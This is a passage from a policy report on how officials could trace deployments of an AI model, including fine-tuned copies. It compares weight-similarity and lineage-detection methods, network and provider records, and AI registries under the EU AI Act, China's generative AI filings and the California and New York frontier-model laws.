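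A tester with the weights can compare them directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads the numbers at the same positions in two models, using 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that might be 15 gigabytes, and calculates several measures of similarity. On one measure, 1 means that the weights follow the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can therefore recognise the compressed copies that a hash misses.

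The researchers tested 15 real models against eight possible parents. The tool identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

The tool compares weights, so it can't detect *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. The new model may imitate the older one without sharing any of its weights.

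Even a high similarity score may not settle a dispute over whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. An agency would need the same comparison before acting on such a score.

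Finding that two models are related doesn't show which came first. The order matters because a flaw introduced during fine-tuning affects the new model and its descendants but not the original. Li and colleagues determine the order using a third model from the same family. They treat each model's weights as a point in space and compare the directions between the points.

Suppose two offices fine-tune the same original model for different purposes. The directions from the original's weights to those of the two new models are usually almost unrelated. The directions from one new model to the original and to the other new model are partly the same, because both lead back towards the original. If the two offices changed the weights by equal amounts and in unrelated ways, the angle would be 90 degrees at the original and 45 degrees at each new model. The method therefore picks the model with the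 widest angle as the parent.

The method chose correctly in 95.3% of parent-child decisions. But Li and colleagues judged its choices against developers' descriptions on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong. The method also needs the weights of all three models, so an agency could use it on models on its own servers but not on models behind a commercial API.

### What each method covers

The table shows what each method can contribute in five settings. Some entries for a fine-tuned copy depend on whether it is on an agency's server or at a provider.

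| Method | Agency server | Commercial API | Vendor product | Fine-tuned copy | Open weights outside any agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network scans | Find the server and perhaps the program that runs the model | Nothing at the provider | Nothing at the vendor | Find the server if the agency owns it | Nothing |
| Traffic records | Little, unless other machines call the server | Show the provider, rarely the model | Show the vendor | Show the provider if it hosts the copy | Nothing |
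| Gateway log | Shows the model if requests pass through | Shows the requested model and the user | Nothing, if the vendor calls the model | Shows the copy's name, perhaps not the original's | Nothing |
| Provider and cloud records | Nothing | Show the account and the model | Show the vendor's account, perhaps not the agency | Show the original if the provider did the training | Perhaps a rented machine or a download |
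| File hash | Identifies exact copies | Needs the file | Needs the file | Does not link it to the original | Identifies an exact copy if someone supplies the file |
| Comparison of weights | Identifies related models | Needs the weights | Needs the weights | Often finds the original if the agency has the file | Works if someone supplies the file |
| Tests of answers | Can identify the model or its parent | Can check the provider's claim | Unreliable if the product adds instructions | Often find the parent | Work if someone supplies the address |

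None of these methods can systematically find open weights running outside federal agencies. A hash or a lineage test can identify such a model only after somebody has found the file or the service. A hospital, a foreign company or a criminal group could run the same weights as the payroll office without appearing in any record a federal official can search.

The methods in the table cover vendors' products only slightly better, because none of them lets an agency reliably identify the model inside a product without help. The vendor or its cloud host has to supply the model's name, either from its usage records or in an AI bill of materials. The agency can ask for logs to support that answer, but it can't easily check it by prompting the product.

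## Do AI registries elsewhere list a more useful unit?

The European Union and China require companies to list some of their AI products in a government register. These registers could give officials information they can't get by scanning networks or questioning a model. California and New York have narrower laws that require developers of the largest models to report on safety.

To compare these lists, suppose researchers find a hidden flaw in a model and an official wants to locate every deployment of it, including fine-tuned copies. The official needs a list that covers those deployments and links each one to the model.

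### What the EU database will contain

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI mainly by purpose. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system *high-risk*, such as choosing between job applicants or grading students. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission, the EU's executive body, must set up a database of these systems and make most of it public. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires entries from:

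- *providers*, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems
- providers that decide a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task
- public bodies that use a high-risk system, and anyone acting on their behalf

Private users don't have to register, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms. If a city council and a bank use the same software to choose staff, only the council needs an entry.

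The form for a high-risk system in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* has fields for the product's trade name, its purpose, the countries where the provider sells it, and a basic description of its data and "operating logic", but none for the underlying model. A provider could name the model in one of the descriptions but does not have to.

A public body's entry must link to the provider's entry. An official who knows that a hiring product is faulty could therefore find every public body that has registered its use. FISMA inventories do not link different agencies' entries for the same product.

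The form leaves out the model because the act regulates systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the act explains that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Agents have no category of their own either. The Commission says an agent will typically count as an AI system and contain a general-purpose model. A provider would therefore have to register an agent that screens job applicants, though not its individual runs. An agent that only corrects employees' bank details probably wouldn't need an entry.

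High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Those that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, will go into separate national registers. Most AI will appear in none of these. While preparing the act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

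### Documents that follow the model

Other parts of the AI Act do deal with the underlying model. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that supply a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many tasks, to give documentation to firms that build it into their own systems. The documentation includes the model's release date, architecture, licence and acceptable uses. Suppliers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough for the act to treat it as a systemic risk.

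The developer gives this documentation to its business customers but doesn't have to send the Commission a list of them. The customers don't have to enter the model's name in the database.

The model's name should still be on file, because the act will require the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation that describes any pre-trained tools it obtained from other companies. Authorities will be able to request that documentation. If the database held 2,000 products, an official could write to all their providers and ask which products used the flawed model. That would be slow, but it is more than FISMA offers for products whose makers the agency has never dealt with.

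Adding a field for the model's name and version to the database would make most of those letters unnecessary. The official could search for the model, find the products that contain it, and follow the links to the public bodies that use them, though private users would still be missing.

### When registration starts

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Standards bodies had published only one of those standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

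| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the act, including the duty to register |
| Second half of 2027 | The Commission plans to open the database |
| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | The main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

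The first three dates don't fit together. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, notes that the amendments did not move the separate registration article, which could mean companies have had to register since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems does not fully apply until December 2027, and the database isn't due to open until then or shortly before.

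A trial version of the database is already online. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Deployments* page listed 22 uses of high-risk systems, but the entries are evidently test data, so there is no meaningful count of EU entries yet. One user is called "Demo Deployer", and another entry lists The Hague's police as using a product called "VisionAI 3000" for education.

Many older products may never appear in the registry. The act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A company that first sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged tool to banks for years without registering it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press in *EU's AI Act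 Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the timetable gives companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially the riskier systems.

If the company replaced the model inside its tool, it might have to register, depending on whether the replacement counted as a significant design change. As with FedRAMP's change notices, that would depend largely on how the company classified the new model.

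### China's two lists

China keeps one list of generative AI services and another of applications that use them. Companies must complete the procedure for one of these lists if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

The latest official figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. A company that offers a generative AI service *files* it with the national regulator. If an application only calls a model that another company has already filed, through an API or another direct method, its maker *registers* it with the local office. For example, a chatbot's developer would file the chatbot, and a travel company that used the chatbot's model to plan trips would register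 its trip planner.

The notice also requires an application that is already available to show, in a prominent place or on its product page, which filed or registered service it uses, along with the model's name and the service's official number. Neither FISMA nor the EU database requires a similar disclosure. If the trip planner's model had a flaw, an official could look for its filing number on other companies' product pages. The official could sometimes follow a chain of two or more companies, because an application can cite a registered service as well as a filed one.

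Both lists are growing quickly. The end-of-2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The August figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

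In the first ten months of 2026, companies registered 520 applications and filed 497 services. But in total there are still only about three registered applications for every four filed services, which seems low for a country with so many apps. Many filed services may be finished products that no other company builds on. Some applications may fall outside the rule, or their makers may not have registered them. The totals don't show which explanation matters most.

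A filing number may also be too broad to identify a model's weights. The regulator recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, when the list contained more than 1,100 services. Developers almost certainly updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates probably don't change the filing. The official could find applications that use a company's model but might not learn which ones use the flawed version.

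An entry also does not show where a model runs. Ten of the services filed between July and October run on mobile phones, so a single filing could cover copies on millions of devices.

The largest gap in China's two lists is internal use. The rules behind both lists, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank could download open weights, fine-tune them and give the resulting model to all its staff without filing anything. Most of the federal deployments that a FISMA inventory should cover are also internal, so a copy of China's system would miss them.

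### What California and New York ask developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a company releases a new model of this size, it must publish a report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

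SB 53 covers models that a developer uses internally, which China's lists leave out. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state could learn from the summary that a developer has given an unreleased model dangerous access to the developer's computers. But the developer doesn't have to report how many copies are running or where.

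New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each entry in the register will represent a company, which may have many models and millions of customers.

Neither state asks developers for a list of customers' deployments. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so a developer reports a release once, however many organisations then run the model. A newly discovered flaw that has not yet hurt anyone also might not count as a critical safety incident. Under these laws, the official would at least know which developer to call, and the developer of a closed model could then identify its direct customers from its own records.

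### Could an official find the flawed model?

None of these lists would lead the official to every deployment:

| List | What one entry stands for | Does it point to the model? | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA system inventory | An agency's information system | Only if staff record the model | Models inside vendors' products; everything outside the federal government |
| EU database | A product, or a public body's use of one | Not directly, but officials can ask the provider | Private users; most uses that are not high-risk; many older products |
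| China's filings | A generative AI service offered to the public | Usually, but perhaps not to the version | Internal use |
| China's registrations | An application that calls a filed model | Yes, through the details on its product page | Internal use; applications outside the rule |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A developer, a model release or an incident | Yes, for the developer's own large models | Customers' deployments |

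China's lists come closest, but they cover only services offered to the public. The EU database will be better for finding which public bodies use a product, if the official already knows that the product contains the model. FISMA inventories cover internal systems, so they are the only lists of the three that should include a payroll office's private server. The official could use the inventory to find the server's owner, who would still have to check which model was on it.

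Fine-tuned copies are a problem for all of these registries. In China, registration is for applications that call a filed model directly, so a company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public may have to file it as a new service with its own number. An official would then need another record to connect the copy with the original.

Joining the lists would be of limited help because they use different names and numbers for the same products, and none of them covers a private company's internal assistant outside the sectors and uses that the laws specify. To pass the test, a register would have to list each deployment with its model, version, original model and owner, and include both private and public users.

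### Objections to a fuller list

Paperwork is the objection that has most affected legislation. The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an "enforcement loophole". The final regulation, which describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", kept the duty but removed two fields from the form. One summarized the provider's reasons for thinking the system was not high-risk. The other listed the countries where the system was available, and was the closest thing on the form to a location.

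The work of keeping a fuller list depends on whether entries are written by hand or generated automatically. If a department had 5,000 deployments and staff spent ten minutes a month updating each entry, the work would take about five full-time employees. A gateway that already records each request could produce many of the same entries automatically. Paperwork is therefore a good reason not to ask people to list every deployment by hand, but a weak reason to leave the model's name off a form that a provider is already filling in.

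China's rules provide useful evidence against another vendor objection, that the choice of model can be a trade secret. Application makers there must show the model's name to customers and competitors, and nearly 1,000 applications have registered anyway. The makers had little choice, so this doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, but it suggests that they can stay in business after naming their models. The EU already expects providers to publish a description of a high-risk system's operating logic, which could easily reveal more than a model's name.

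A list of deployments could also help attackers. If it showed which police forces used a flawed model, a criminal could target them before anyone fixed the flaw. EU legislators took this risk seriously enough to hide entries for law-enforcement and migration systems from the public. Those entries still identify the product and link it to the public bodies that use it, so authorized officials can trace them. Someone could still break into a restricted database, but its designers could limit the damage by storing a contact for each deployment's owner and leaving out network addresses, since officials mainly need to know whom to call.

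False confidence is a harder problem. The Agriculture Department's inspector general warned of it in self-reported AI inventories, and the EU's trial database already encourages it. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", although private users don't have to register and most AI systems fall outside the rules. A longer list could make this worse, because people are more likely to trust a register with 100,000 entries than one with 22.

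An official who finds 40 deployments of a flawed model in a register needs to know whether there are probably 45 in total or 400. The register's operator could estimate this by regularly checking a sample of organisations for unreported deployments, and could publish the share missing beside the list.
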